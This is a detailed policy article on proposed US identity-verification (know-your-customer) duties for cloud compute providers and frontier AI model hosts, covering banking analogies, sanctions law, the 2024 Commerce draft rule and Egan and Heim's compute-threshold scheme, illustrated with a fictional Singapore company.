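# Proposals to Require Identity Verification for Access to Frontier AI Models

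## What it means to verify the customers of an AI model

Since 2023, US legislators and policy institutes have proposed requiring companies that sell access to advanced AI, or to the computing power behind it, to identify their customers. The most extensive proposals would require companies to collect identity details, check them, keep records and report suspicious foreign use to the government. The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which bills define by the amount of computation used to train them or by what they can do. Banks already have a similar duty, known as know-your-customer (KYC), and the proposals borrow much of its vocabulary.

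Supporters argue mainly from national security. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying certain AI chips but not from renting them over the internet from cloud companies, which had no obligation to verify their customers. They also had domestic dangers in mind, such as a future model that helps an amateur design a biological weapon. In early 2026, US developers accused Chinese competitors of copying their models through fake accounts, and attention moved from cloud companies to the companies that sell access to models. The objections concern privacy, competitiveness and enforcement. Many harmless users would have to hand over identity documents, foreign customers might switch to suppliers with weaker identity checks, and a determined adversary can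 buy an account that somebody else has verified.

Part of the dispute is about which company should verify customers, and that depends on how a customer accesses the model.

### Three routes to a model

Customers usually use a frontier model without having a copy of it. Their software sends requests through an API (application programming interface) to a model running on someone else's computers, and gets answers back. The company that runs the model is the model host, which may or may not be the company that built the model.

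The simplest route is an account with the developer. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a policy paper from the Center for a New American Security, sorts what a host can observe about a user into four groups:

- prompts, meaning what the user asks for
- identity signals, such as the email address, payment card, billing address and account key
- network signals, chiefly the internet address and whether it fits the account's stated location
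- behavior over time, for instance the same template turning up across many accounts

A developer that serves its own API has a near-complete view of all four, but these are only signals. An email address and a working card do not establish who the customer is. The purpose of a verification duty is to link these details to a known person or company.

Cloud providers often sell access to models that developers also sell directly. When a customer uses Anthropic's Claude through Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the request goes to AWS, which hosts the model, and Anthropic may see little or nothing of it. AWS promises customers that it will not share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. A rule that required only developers to verify customers could therefore miss people who use the models through a cloud provider.

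The last route is through a reseller, which buys access and sells it on, with or without permission. OpenRouter, for example, offers many companies' models through a single API. Such a service can present its own credentials and internet address to the host, so the host sees a request from OpenRouter and can't tell who the real user is. OpenRouter holds the data that would connect the two but, as CNAS notes, has no obligation to share them. Unauthorized resellers, which CNAS calls transfer stations, sell access in places where the developer does not offer it. Some of them pass requests along and can read the prompts, while others only sell login details and see very little. Customers of both kinds are paying for concealment. No reseller can hide the text of the prompt from the host, however, because the model needs it to produce an answer.

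### The parts of a KYC duty

US banks are subject to the Bank Secrecy Act, which the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) enforces. The full banking version of know-your-customer (KYC) checks has seven parts: collecting identity data, verifying it, finding the owners behind a company, checking customers against government lists, monitoring, keeping records and reporting. A proposal for AI can adopt all of these or just a few.

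eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, from the government's online code of regulations, obliges banks to have a customer identification program, a written procedure for collecting and checking identities. Before opening an account the bank must obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth. A US person gives a taxpayer number. A foreigner can give a passport number and the country of issue instead, or the number of another government document that bears a photograph. A company gives a place of business.

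The bank may verify a customer's identity within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can examine documents, such as a passport or driver's license for a person or articles of incorporation for a company. It can also compare the customer's answers with a credit bureau or public database, or check references with other banks. It has to reach a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. The written procedure must also cover what happens when verification fails, including when the bank refuses to open an account, what the customer may do with an account while the bank is still trying to verify them, and when the bank closes it.

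A company can pass both steps without revealing its real owners, so verifiers also look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls a corporate customer. eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* defines the term as every individual who holds 25 percent or more of the company, directly or indirectly, plus one person who runs it. In a fictional example, the founder of Batu Analytics, a software company in Singapore, runs it and owns 40 percent. A holding company abroad owns the other 60 percent. Three investors own 50, 40 and 10 percent of the holding company, which gives them indirect stakes of 30, 24 and 6 percent in Batu. A bank would have to identify the founder and the first investor, but it would not have to identify the second, whose 24 percent stake is just below the threshold.

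The bank also gets most of this from Batu itself. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), its guidance on customer due diligence, confirms that a bank may rely on what the company's representative tells it about ownership, unless the bank knows of facts that cast doubt on the answer. The bank must still verify the identity of each person named, but it may accept a photocopy of a passport. Since February 2026, a bank has not had to repeat these steps each time an existing customer opens another account. An outside check has also weakened. Egan and Heim described a new federal registry of company owners, due to start in January 2024, as FinCEN's response to shell companies. FinCEN exempted US companies from that registry in March 2025, and Cherry Bekaert, an accounting and consulting firm, reports that a final rule has made the exemption permanent but kept the banks' own duty to identify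 owners.

The identification rule also requires a bank to check customers against federal lists of known or suspected terrorists. The bank then monitors each customer for as long as the relationship lasts. FinCEN expects a bank to understand what a customer wants the account for, because it cannot otherwise notice transactions that do not fit. The bank keeps the customer's identifying details for five years after the account closes, and keeps its notes on how it verified them for five years after they are made.

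eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is evading the reporting rules, or that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank must file within 30 days of first noticing the facts, or within 60 if it cannot yet identify a suspect. It must also report ongoing money laundering immediately by telephone. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing. It must keep a copy for five years.

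A bank may rely on another institution's identity check only if that institution is itself under federal anti-money-laundering rules and certifies every year, by contract, that it is doing the work. AI resellers are under no comparable rules, so a model host that accepts a reseller's word about its users is relying on an assurance that a bank could not accept. The system's early history also matters to any attempt to copy it. By Egan and Heim's account, regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston. Reports then rose sharply, and so did evasion, as customers broke up cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting line, a practice known as structuring, which Congress later made a crime.

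### Where the duty can fall

Suppose Batu Analytics wants to sell a translation product. It can buy AI chips, rent them, or pay for answers from someone else's model. Each choice gives a different company the bank's role of verifying the customer.

If Batu buys chips, the seller can check Batu once, at the sale. Egan and Heim think this is a blunt instrument, because the United States cannot take exported chips back or control what the buyer does with them, and someone can combine small purchases into a large cluster. If Batu's holding company ships the servers to a third country a month later, the seller's file on Batu will still be accurate but will no longer describe the user.

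A provider that rents out computing, by contrast, can cut Batu off at any moment. The trade calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which covers computing, storage or networking on which the customer runs software of its choice. The provider bills by the hour, so it knows how much computation Batu has used. It also knows how the chips are networked, which gives some indication of whether Batu is training a model or only running one. Egan and Heim count it as an advantage that the provider can know all this without reading the customer's code or data. Not seeing the code or data also limits what the provider can verify. It might notice that Batu has ordered far more chips than a translation product needs, but it would have to take Batu's word for what the model is learning. Batu could also split the work among several providers, the computing version of structuring, and antitrust law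 may restrict how much information those competitors can share.

Now suppose Batu opens an API account instead of getting chips. If anyone rents computing power in this case, it is the model's developer, so a KYC duty on the computing provider would identify the developer but not Batu. Only the model host, or a reseller in between, can identify Batu. The host can also read the prompts, which gives it some chance of distinguishing the translation of manuals from adversarial distillation, the unauthorized, large-scale use of one model's answers to train a competing model. But if Batu comes through OpenRouter, the host's direct customer is OpenRouter, and a duty that covers only direct customers would not require the host to identify Batu. A duty on the host does not apply at all if Batu downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run without an account at the developer. Only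 the chip seller and the computing provider can then do any checking.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft each rent out computing power and also host models. A text that covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS) may therefore apply to some of a company's products and not others, depending on how it defines IaaS. A duty that applies only to foreign persons (roughly, people and entities that are not US persons, though the wording varies between texts) still affects Americans, because a provider has to learn something about every customer to tell who is foreign.

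### What already binds a model host

Running an AI model does not by itself make a company subject to the banking rules. The identification rule quoted above covers banks, and the beneficial-owner rule covers banks, credit unions, mutual funds and certain securities and commodities firms. Sanctions law applies to every US company, including those that host models. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the Specially Designated Nationals List, which names people and companies with whom US persons may not deal. Some sanctions programs also cover whole countries, and OFAC gives Cuba and North Korea as examples of places to which it typically bans all exports of services. A US host therefore needs a license or an exemption to serve a listed company or a user in North Korea.

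The host can largely decide how to check whether its customers are on a sanctions list. OFAC's *If my financial institution receives a wire going to an embassy*, a set of answers for financial firms, states that no rule requires a firm to scan customers or use screening software, but the law forbids doing business with a sanctioned party. In its 2019 compliance framework, OFAC "strongly encourages" but does not require a formal compliance program, and it may reduce a penalty for a company that has an effective one. The risk of liability still gives hosts a reason to check. *OFAC FAQ 65*, a page on a sanctions law site, quotes OFAC guidance under which a company can owe civil penalties even if it had no reason to know that a deal was illegal.

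Ownership matters here too, but the threshold differs from the one banks use. A blocked person is someone whose property US persons must freeze, and any company in which a blocked person owns 50 percent or more is also blocked, even if it appears on no list. If OFAC listed Batu's first investor, the holding company would be blocked because he owns half of it. Batu would be blocked too because the holding company owns 60 percent of it, even though his indirect stake is only 30 percent. A host that screened only the name "Batu Analytics" would find no match.

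The nearest precedent for a model host that sells through resellers is a sanctions case over Microsoft's software licenses. OFAC (2023) announced a settlement of about $2.98 million over 1,339 apparent violations between 2012 and 2019, in which Microsoft software and related services worth some $12 million reached sanctioned parties, most of them in Russia or Crimea. Many of the sales ran through distributors and resellers, and Microsoft often lacked complete or accurate information about the final customer. Its screening missed companies at least half owned by parties on the sanctions list, and names in Cyrillic or Chinese script. Some employees in Russia used a pseudonym to get a rejected customer approved. The maximum penalty was about $405 million, but OFAC settled for much less, partly because Microsoft reported itself. OFAC has since reached a settlement with a software company that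 had an even looser connection to the transactions. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, the crypto wallet maker Exodus settled for $3.1 million in December 2025, although it processed no transactions itself and only gave users access to other companies' services.

Sanctions law still leaves most foreign customers unidentified. If none of Batu's owners is on a sanctions list or in an embargoed country, a host can serve Batu without learning who they are. Export controls did not fill that gap as of June 2, 2026, the date of the CNAS paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs those controls, keeps its own Entity List of foreign parties that may not receive controlled items without a license. But according to CNAS, BIS did not regard answers sent over an API as controlled items, so even a company on the Entity List might lawfully have bought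 them.

Some developers voluntarily verify certain customers. CNAS lists identity screening when customers open accounts among the defenses that developers and cloud providers have already built. Based on the scale of the copying campaigns, it judges that those defenses are not enough.

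## The cloud customer rules of 2021 to 2024

In January 2021 the federal government began work on a rule requiring companies that rent out computing power to identify their foreign customers. The rule was meant to stop hackers from renting American servers. The government added AI to the plan in October 2023, and the Commerce Department published a full draft in January 2024. Bills in Congress have since reused much of the draft's wording. The draft's definition of a cloud service probably excludes model hosts that only sell answers from a model.

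### Executive Order 13984

The first step was Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021), which Trump signed on January 19, the last full day of his first term. Foreign hackers were renting servers from US cloud companies to steal intellectual property and attack critical infrastructure. When investigators used legal process to get a customer's details, the hackers could move to other rented servers and destroy the evidence before the investigators received them. Foreign resellers made this easier because they stood between the hackers and the American companies that owned the servers. Trump wanted a record of each foreign customer that would remain after the customer left.

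The order draws on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block or regulate transactions with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency. It relies on an emergency over cyberattacks from abroad, declared in April 2015. IEEPA let Trump act without a new law, and it probably explains why the duty to verify covers only foreign persons. IEEPA also carries heavy penalties, since willfully violating a rule issued under it is a crime.

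The order itself bound only the government. It gave Commerce 180 days to propose regulations that would require US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account. Providers would have to keep the customer's name, national identification number, address, payment details, email address and telephone number, and log the IP address, date and time of each use of the account. Commerce had to avoid placing an undue burden on providers, and it could exempt a provider that already followed good security practices against abuse.

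The order also told Commerce to write rules for "special measures", under which it could restrict or ban accounts held by particular foreigners or by people in particular countries. It required the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security to recommend ways to get cloud companies to share information with each other voluntarily.

Trump's national security adviser said the order closed a "longstanding, critical, security loophole" (O'Brien, 2021). But the loophole stayed open while Commerce missed the deadline, asked the public for suggestions in September 2021, and published its draft three years after the order.

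### Executive Order 14110

By then President Biden had added to Commerce's instructions with Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI from October 2023. The draft, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), carries out both presidents' orders and summarizes Biden's. His order required Commerce to make cloud providers report any foreign person who uses their services to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce would decide which technical features brought a model under this requirement. Providers would have to report at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run.

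Biden's order also covered foreign resellers, a problem raised in Trump's order. A US provider would have to ensure that its foreign resellers verified their own foreign customers. It could not let a foreign reseller sell its services unless the reseller reported large training runs to the provider, which would then send the reports to Commerce.

These additions extended the rule's purpose beyond helping investigators use customer files to find out who was behind an attack after it happened. Reports on training runs also let the government learn what a foreign customer is building before anyone has used it. This makes the provider's job harder, because the provider has to notice what customers are doing with the machines as well as identify them.

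### Who would have had to identify whom

The 2024 draft is a proposed rule, so nobody has to comply until the agency has taken comments and issued a final version. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed to cover every US person that offers IaaS, with no exception for small companies. US resellers of IaaS would count as providers, but a US provider's foreign subsidiary would not, so a subsidiary that rents out its own data center abroad would fall outside the rule. If the subsidiary resold access to its parent's servers, it would seem to count as a foreign reseller, and the parent would have to supervise it.

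The definition of a US person covers citizens, permanent residents, companies organized under US law and anyone located in the United States, so a Chinese student in Boston would count. A Delaware company would also count, but the provider would have to check its owners too, because a single foreign beneficial owner would bring the account under the rule.

BIS used the banks' 25 percent threshold for beneficial owners and added anyone who exercises "substantial control" over the customer. It asked for suggestions on that phrase. If indirect stakes count the same way as they do for banks, a provider would have to identify the same two people as a bank would for Batu Analytics, the fictional Singapore company.

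Before opening an account, a provider would have to obtain from each foreign customer and each foreign beneficial owner:

- a full legal name or, for a company, every name it does business under
- an address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- for a company, the country whose law it is organized under and the names of its beneficial owners
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or a cryptocurrency wallet
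- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach or manage the account, with the date and time of each access

The last item, a running log that a provider can only build up after the account opens, has no counterpart in the banks' list. BIS left out the national identification number that Trump's order had listed, having concluded from public comments that checking such numbers would be unduly burdensome and unnecessary. A foreigner could therefore rent a server without giving the passport number that a bank would normally want.

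The preamble and the draft regulation differ on what information Americans would have to provide, but under both, Americans would have to show that the rule did not apply to them. According to the preamble, providers would collect the minimum data from every applicant. The regulation would require the full list only from foreigners, but providers would still have to collect enough from everyone to determine who is American, and to check any claim to be American with "reasonable due diligence".

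The provider could verify a foreign customer's identity with documents, other methods or both, so long as it reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would have to do this before opening the account, whereas a bank may finish afterward. Yet BIS also wanted each provider to write down the terms for using an account during verification, and it asked commenters whether to allow such access at all. The written program would have to cover refusals, closures and some form of redress for honest customers who failed the check. Customers would have to tell the provider when they added a beneficial owner, and the provider would have to recheck its information periodically.

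A US reseller could adopt its supplier's identification program by agreement. A US provider would have to ensure that each of its foreign resellers ran a program that met the required standard, and give Commerce a copy of any reseller's program within ten days of a request. If there was evidence that a foreign reseller had no working program or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, the provider would have to take steps to close the account. If the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

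Providers would keep the identity records for two years after the account closed or after its last use, against five years for banks. Each provider would also certify its program to Commerce every year, and a new provider would have to do so before serving its first foreign customer. The form asks for a good deal of information:

- the tools the provider uses to verify identities and to detect attacks and large training runs
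- the number of customers and a list of all foreign resellers
- the number of foreign accounts still unverified, and the date on which the provider will cut each one off

Commerce could follow up by inspecting the written program or requesting an audit. It expected to require compliance within a year of publishing a final rule.

Unlike banks, providers would have no general duty under the draft to file suspicious activity reports. They would have to report malicious activity they discovered through a foreign reseller, but for ordinary customers BIS only asked whether it should require providers to submit "red flags", meaning signs of possible malicious activity.

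### Reports on large training runs

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) draft, a provider must report when it has "knowledge" of a transaction that results, or could result, in a foreign person training a large AI model covered by the rule. The definition of knowledge, which BIS took from the export control regulations, includes awareness that such a transaction is highly probable. The government may infer that awareness from a company's willful avoidance of the facts. A provider would not have to read its customers' data, but it could not safely ignore an order for thousands of linked processors.

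The provider would have to report within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have the same 15 days to report to its US provider, which would have to file with Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Commerce could ask follow-up questions, and the answers would be due within another 15 days. If a reseller still did not report after a warning, the provider would have to suspend the reseller.

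Each report would give the customer's identity in the same detail as the account file. It would also estimate the number of computing operations in the training run, state when the run would start and finish, and name the main type of AI chip. Finally, it would describe how the trained model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) are protected, and any incident in the past four years in which someone gained unauthorized access to weights or source code. A cloud company could estimate the computation from its own records, but it would presumably have to ask the customer for much of the security history.

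BIS gave four examples of reportable deals. In the simplest, a foreign company signs up to train a large model on a US provider's machines. In the second, a US company invests in a foreign one and pays part of the investment in computing credits, with reason to believe that the foreign company will use them to train such a model. In the third, a deal becomes reportable partway through because the model turns out to be more capable than the parties expected. In the fourth, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on machines in somebody else's building, and the US company has to report the deal rather than the building's owner.

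BIS did not specify how large a model had to be to qualify. A model would qualify if it had the technical features of a "dual-use foundation model", or other "technical parameters of concern", and could aid or automate some part of a cyberattack. Commerce would publish the technical conditions later and keep them up to date, possibly as an amount of computation. The law firm Morrison Foerster warned in *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* that the definition could capture all sufficiently large models. That seems right, because the list of worrying capabilities includes social engineering, and any good general-purpose model can write a convincing phishing email. The capability test would exclude very few models, so the rule's coverage would depend almost entirely on a threshold that Commerce had yet to choose.

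### Special measures, exemptions and penalties

The Bureau of Industry and Security draft relies on the special measures from Trump's order to stop people from renting servers, because identification and reporting would not. The secretary of commerce could ban or set conditions on accounts for people in a country where a significant number of foreigners were obtaining or reselling US cloud services for cyberattacks. The secretary could restrict the accounts of an individual foreign person with a pattern of such conduct in the same ways. The secretary would first have to consult other departments, including State, Treasury and Defense, and consider whether the measure would put US providers at a significant competitive disadvantage. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the secretary renewed it.

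The draft is unclear about when a measure would start. One paragraph imposes it as soon as the secretary issues the decision. Another gives providers at least 180 days before they have to act. According to the preamble, the decision takes effect 30 days after publication.

*Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggested that the rule could close off Chinese companies' remote access to chips that they may not import. The rule's text supports a weaker claim, because a Chinese company that passed the identity check could still have rented the chips, though its provider would have had to report a large enough training run. A special measure requires grounds connected with cyberattacks, and training a large model is not such a ground by itself. Commerce kept the option of reviewing a deal under its separate powers over technology supply chains, so a report might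 have led to a ban that way.

Commerce could exempt a provider from the identification duty if the provider set up a program to deter abuse. Under the program, the provider would have to look for red flags, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, and respond to them, for example by watching the account, closing it or calling the police. The provider's board or senior management would have to approve the program. Commerce would also consider whether the provider had joined an industry group for sharing threat data and whether it cooperated voluntarily with law enforcement, which would give providers seeking the exemption a reason to cooperate.

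The exemption does not cover the duty to report training runs. An exempt provider could rent processors to Batu without verifying anyone's identity, but if Batu then trained a large enough model, the provider would have to report to Commerce the names and addresses of owners it had never been required to check.

IEEPA sets the penalties. A civil fine could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is more. A willful violation could bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Failing to set up an identification program or to file the annual certification would count as a violation.

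### Commerce's cost estimate

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the rule would cost US companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mostly because BIS did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low figure assumes 25 providers and the high one 1,837. BIS reached the higher count by adding every telecommunications reseller in the country, though it conceded that most of them probably do not resell cloud services. Checking new customers and updating the written programs account for more than four-fifths of the high figure.

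BIS assumed that each company would open between 100 and 1,000 accounts a year that fell under the rule, and that checking each account would take a manager 20 minutes, at a cost of about $39. The number of accounts looks far too low for the four large providers that, as BIS itself observed, dominate the market. If one of them opened a million accounts for foreign customers in a year, the checks would cost it $39 million at the same rate, although automation would surely reduce that.

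BIS's total leaves out what foreign resellers would spend on their own programs, because that cost would fall abroad. BIS also gave no dollar estimate of the business that might be lost to foreign cloud companies, or of the rule's benefits. The arithmetic is also wrong in places. BIS priced the government's own work at $409,200, but the numbers it gives (500 notifications, two staff, ten hours each, $102.30 an hour) multiply to $1,023,000. The estimate therefore can't settle whether the rule would have been too expensive.

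### Rented processors and a finished model

Suppose Batu rents processors from a US cloud company and trains a translation model on them. A few months later, it abandons that model and pays an American developer for API access to a finished one. Whether the rule covers each purchase depends on the definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which the Bureau of Industry and Security took from Trump's 2021 order.

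The definition covers a product only if it provides "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources" and lets the customer install and run software that is "not predefined", from a single application to a whole operating system.

Batu's first purchase meets both conditions because Batu gets processors and installs whatever it likes on them, including its own training code. The cloud company would have to verify Batu and its foreign owners, log its visits and keep the records. It would also have to report the training run if the model was large enough, though a translation model might well be too small.

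In the second purchase, Batu sends text and gets text back. The developer's processors do work for Batu, so the first condition is arguably met. But the developer chose the model and the software around it, and Batu cannot replace either. On the natural reading, that software is predefined, so the API falls outside the definition. A developer that sold only API access would then not be an IaaS provider and would have no duties under the draft.

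BIS's own commentary provides a respectable case for the opposite reading. BIS says the definition covers every service in which the customer contracts for access to hardware that the customer does not control. Its examples are content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors, proxy services, and domain name resolution, which turns a web address into a numerical one. A customer of a domain name resolution service doesn't normally install software on the provider's machines, so if that service counts as IaaS, it is hard to see why a model API should not.

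This argument would make the second condition redundant. BIS copied the words "not predefined" into its proposed regulation, and a commentary cannot remove them. In 2021, some commenters had asked for a narrow definition that excluded companies selling only finished software or development platforms over the internet, while others wanted the widest definition possible. BIS kept the order's wording and did not expressly include or exclude either kind of service. The text favors the developer, but the commentary leaves enough doubt that a final rule would have needed to settle the question.

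The definition's reference to "managed" services, in which the provider looks after part of the system, describes varieties of IaaS. Another argument is that a model API might be an extreme case of a managed service, but it would have to qualify as IaaS first.

A prompt is input to software that someone else has installed, much like a search query, so calling it a program because it tells the model what to do stretches the word. The case for applying the definition is stronger when the product is more flexible. If the developer also gave Batu a virtual computer on which an AI agent could install programs and run Batu's own code, that part of the service would fit the definition quite well. Fine-tuning, in which a customer supplies data to adjust a model, is an intermediate case, because it counts as "training" under the draft but the customer still does not choose the software.

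The answer also depends on how Batu reaches the model. If it uses a cloud company's model service, it will usually need a general account with that company, which also lets it rent servers. The cloud company would probably have to verify Batu's identity when Batu opened the account, even if Batu only ever used the model. If Batu sent the same prompts to the same model directly through the developer, this rule would not require the developer to check its identity.

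Cloud companies might also have had to report some purchases of answers from AI models. BIS defined a transaction as any transfer of value and did not expressly limit reportable transactions to server rentals. If Batu bought answers from a cloud company's model service, and the company knew he was using them to train a large model of his own, the purchase could be reportable on a literal reading. I would not put much weight on this reading, since all four of BIS's examples concern the computing power for the training itself. Even on this reading, a developer that sells only API access would not have to report, because the requirement applies only to IaaS providers.

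### Comments and replies

Commerce took two rounds of comments. The first, on its September 2021 request for suggestions, drew 21 responses. The Bureau of Industry and Security summarized and answered them in the draft rule without naming the commenters, so readers cannot tell from the summary which comments came from cloud companies and trade groups and which came from civil liberties groups.

Most commenters worried about cost, and many of their requests were for flexibility, so that each provider could match its checks to its own risks. BIS largely agreed and left the choice of verification methods to providers. Commenters also reported that cloud companies had no common practice for checking identity, although they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment.

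Some commenters argued that identity checks would be futile because capable hackers know how to get around them. BIS did not reply directly, but its stated purpose for keeping records, to help investigators afterward, is the closest it came to an answer. Even if the checks stop nobody from opening an account, a false name with a real payment trail and a log of internet addresses may still be useful to investigators.

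Some commenters expected the threat of special measures to drive foreign customers to cloud companies based outside the United States. BIS replied that it had tried to keep costs down, and its draft requires the secretary to consider competitive harm before imposing a measure. That requirement does not apply to the everyday identity checks, which could also put customers off.

Some commenters on privacy wanted any data collection to comply with European and Californian privacy law. Many others wanted the government to have easier access to the records of companies that register internet domain names, which had become harder to get since the European law took effect. BIS answered that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by an exemption, but it did not address each item individually. The draft requires providers to limit access to the files to employees who need them,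 and to protect the files by encryption or other means.

Commenters also disagreed about exemptions. Many hoped providers with good security practices would be exempt from the identity checks, while some thought any exemption would defeat the purpose of Trump's order. BIS sided with those who favored exemptions.

The second round of comments, on the draft itself, closed on April 29, 2024. BIS had asked whether the data on its list would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones, and whether providers should have to securely delete the data of customers who turned out to be American. An agency normally answers such comments when it issues a final rule.

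### After the revocation of Order 14110

On January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump revoked Biden's Order 14110. He left in place his own Order 13984 and the national emergency it depends on. Commerce is therefore still instructed to propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers, and it can still impose special measures once it has issued the rules for them.

The parts that came from Biden's order (Order 14110) have a weaker legal basis, though some are weaker than others. Trump's 2021 order (Order 13984) describes foreign resellers as a problem and calls for procedures to verify anyone who sublets a cloud service, so Commerce could plausibly base the reseller duties on it. The duty to report training runs is harder to defend because Trump's order does not mention AI. Commerce might cite that order's general authority to require record-keeping on foreign transactions,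 and the draft's formal list of legal authorities does include Trump's order and not Biden's. Even so, a duty to notify the government about a customer's AI model goes well beyond keeping records on who rented a server.

Revoking the order did not withdraw the draft rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. Commerce had other priorities by then, and the Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for fiscal 2025 already did not include the draft among the most important upcoming BIS actions. The fiscal 2026 statement names three BIS projects, on AI export controls, copper tariffs and drones. A July news report from MLex, *US Commerce hints at copper inclusions process, AI export control plan* (2026), describes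 the same three.

These plans cover only the top priorities, so the draft's absence does not mean it has been withdrawn. In December 2026 the draft is most likely dormant, neither finalized nor formally ended. Reviving it would take some redrafting, because it has lost half of its mandate and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Redesignation of Regulations for Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services* (2024) moved the regulations it would amend to a different part of the federal code. Until Commerce issues a final version, a cloud company that rents processors to Batu has no duty under the draft to find out who owns Batu.

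## Early policy proposals, 2023 and 2024

While Commerce was preparing its cloud rule, researchers, Microsoft and members of Congress published their own proposals. Some proposed identifying customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, and others proposed identifying the people who use a finished model. These nonbinding recommendations set out the two main reasons at the time for checking AI customers, which lead to quite different duties.

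### Customers who train large models

CNAS (2023) suggested in July 2023 that the government require KYC-style checks on users of large amounts of computing power. Egan and Heim developed the idea in detail that October. Their scheme would apply only to customers whose rented chips performed more than a threshold number of arithmetic operations in total. They proposed initially setting the threshold at about the number used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two of the most capable models of 2023. By one estimate GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, so only a handful of developers would exceed the threshold, and those could afford to comply.

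A provider can estimate a customer's total computation from its own bills. A customer renting 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, would reach a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 order, after about 289 days. Egan and Heim wanted warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which this customer would reach around days 145 and 231. If the provider had not finished its checks when the customer reached the threshold, it would have to cut the customer off.

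The provider could only estimate the number of operations, because it can't see how efficiently the customer's software uses the chips and would have to assume a rate. Developers also run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim noted that the whole project may take two to four times as much computation as that run alone. They expected few borderline cases, though, because most customers would stay far below the threshold and anyone who wanted thousands of chips would normally have to negotiate with a sales team first.

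A fixed threshold would soon cover more companies. Egan and Heim assumed that the computation used in training doubles every six to 12 months, so the largest training runs would use eight to 64 times as much after three years. They therefore wanted the government and industry to review the threshold regularly, lowering it if better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous and raising it if society became better at coping with the risks.

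Above the threshold, a provider would collect more than a bank does. Egan and Heim's list, offered as a starting point for talks with industry, includes incorporation papers, the names of directors, board members and senior managers, and the birth date, nationality, home address and government identification number of each owner and key employee. The provider would check the answers against government registries, ask what the computing was for, and look into anyone the customer was subletting it to. It would then watch for changes, such as signs that a customer who had asked only to run a model was training one.

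The government would also define "high-risk" profiles, and providers would have to report customers who matched one. The suggested warning signs included these:

- the customer is on a sanctions list or the Entity List
- its owners, board or managers have strong ties to a country of concern, or it moves large amounts of data to or from one
- the source of its money is unclear
- it asks for far more computation than the leading models of the day normally need

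An American start-up could set off the last warning just by placing a very large order. That seems intended, since Egan and Heim wanted the scheme to alert the government early to sudden advances in AI. Unlike the 2024 Commerce draft, the scheme would cover American customers as well as foreign ones.

Egan and Heim recommended building on Trump's 2021 order and issuing a new one if it proved too narrow, for instance to reach chip sellers and companies that train models on their own machines. But the 2021 order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which concerns foreign parties, so checks on American customers would have needed some other legal authority.

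They also suggested merging the two schemes into tiers, with a light identity check for every cloud customer that Trump's order covers and the full investigation for those above the threshold. Batu Analytics, with its small translation model, would probably only ever need the light check.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would run the scheme, develop the rules with industry and carry out spot checks. It could also order a provider to suspend a customer. Egan and Heim wanted substantial penalties for deliberate violations, given the banks' early record. They also suggested paying employees who reported their own companies.

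Identification by itself would not keep anyone out, so Egan and Heim recommended a separate change to the export rules: a company on the Entity List would need a license to rent computing above the threshold. They thought rented computing had an advantage over chip sales because a provider could let a Chinese company rent a few chips, stop it at a set total, and lower that total if relations worsened.

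A bill introduced in the House in July 2023 would have gone further and prohibited support for any remote use of controlled chips by actors in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because they thought American cloud companies would lose business while China built up its own capacity or found computing elsewhere.

Egan and Heim conceded that their scheme had gaps. Some specialized models that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons need little computation, so the threshold would miss them. Some cloud services make it technically impossible for providers to see customers' work. If the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy might also move to countries with looser rules. Egan and Heim hoped to prevent that with an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

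The paper covers the development of models and deliberately leaves inference, the running of a finished model, for later work. This is its largest gap, because someone who paid for API access to plan an attack would use far too little computing power to trigger a check.

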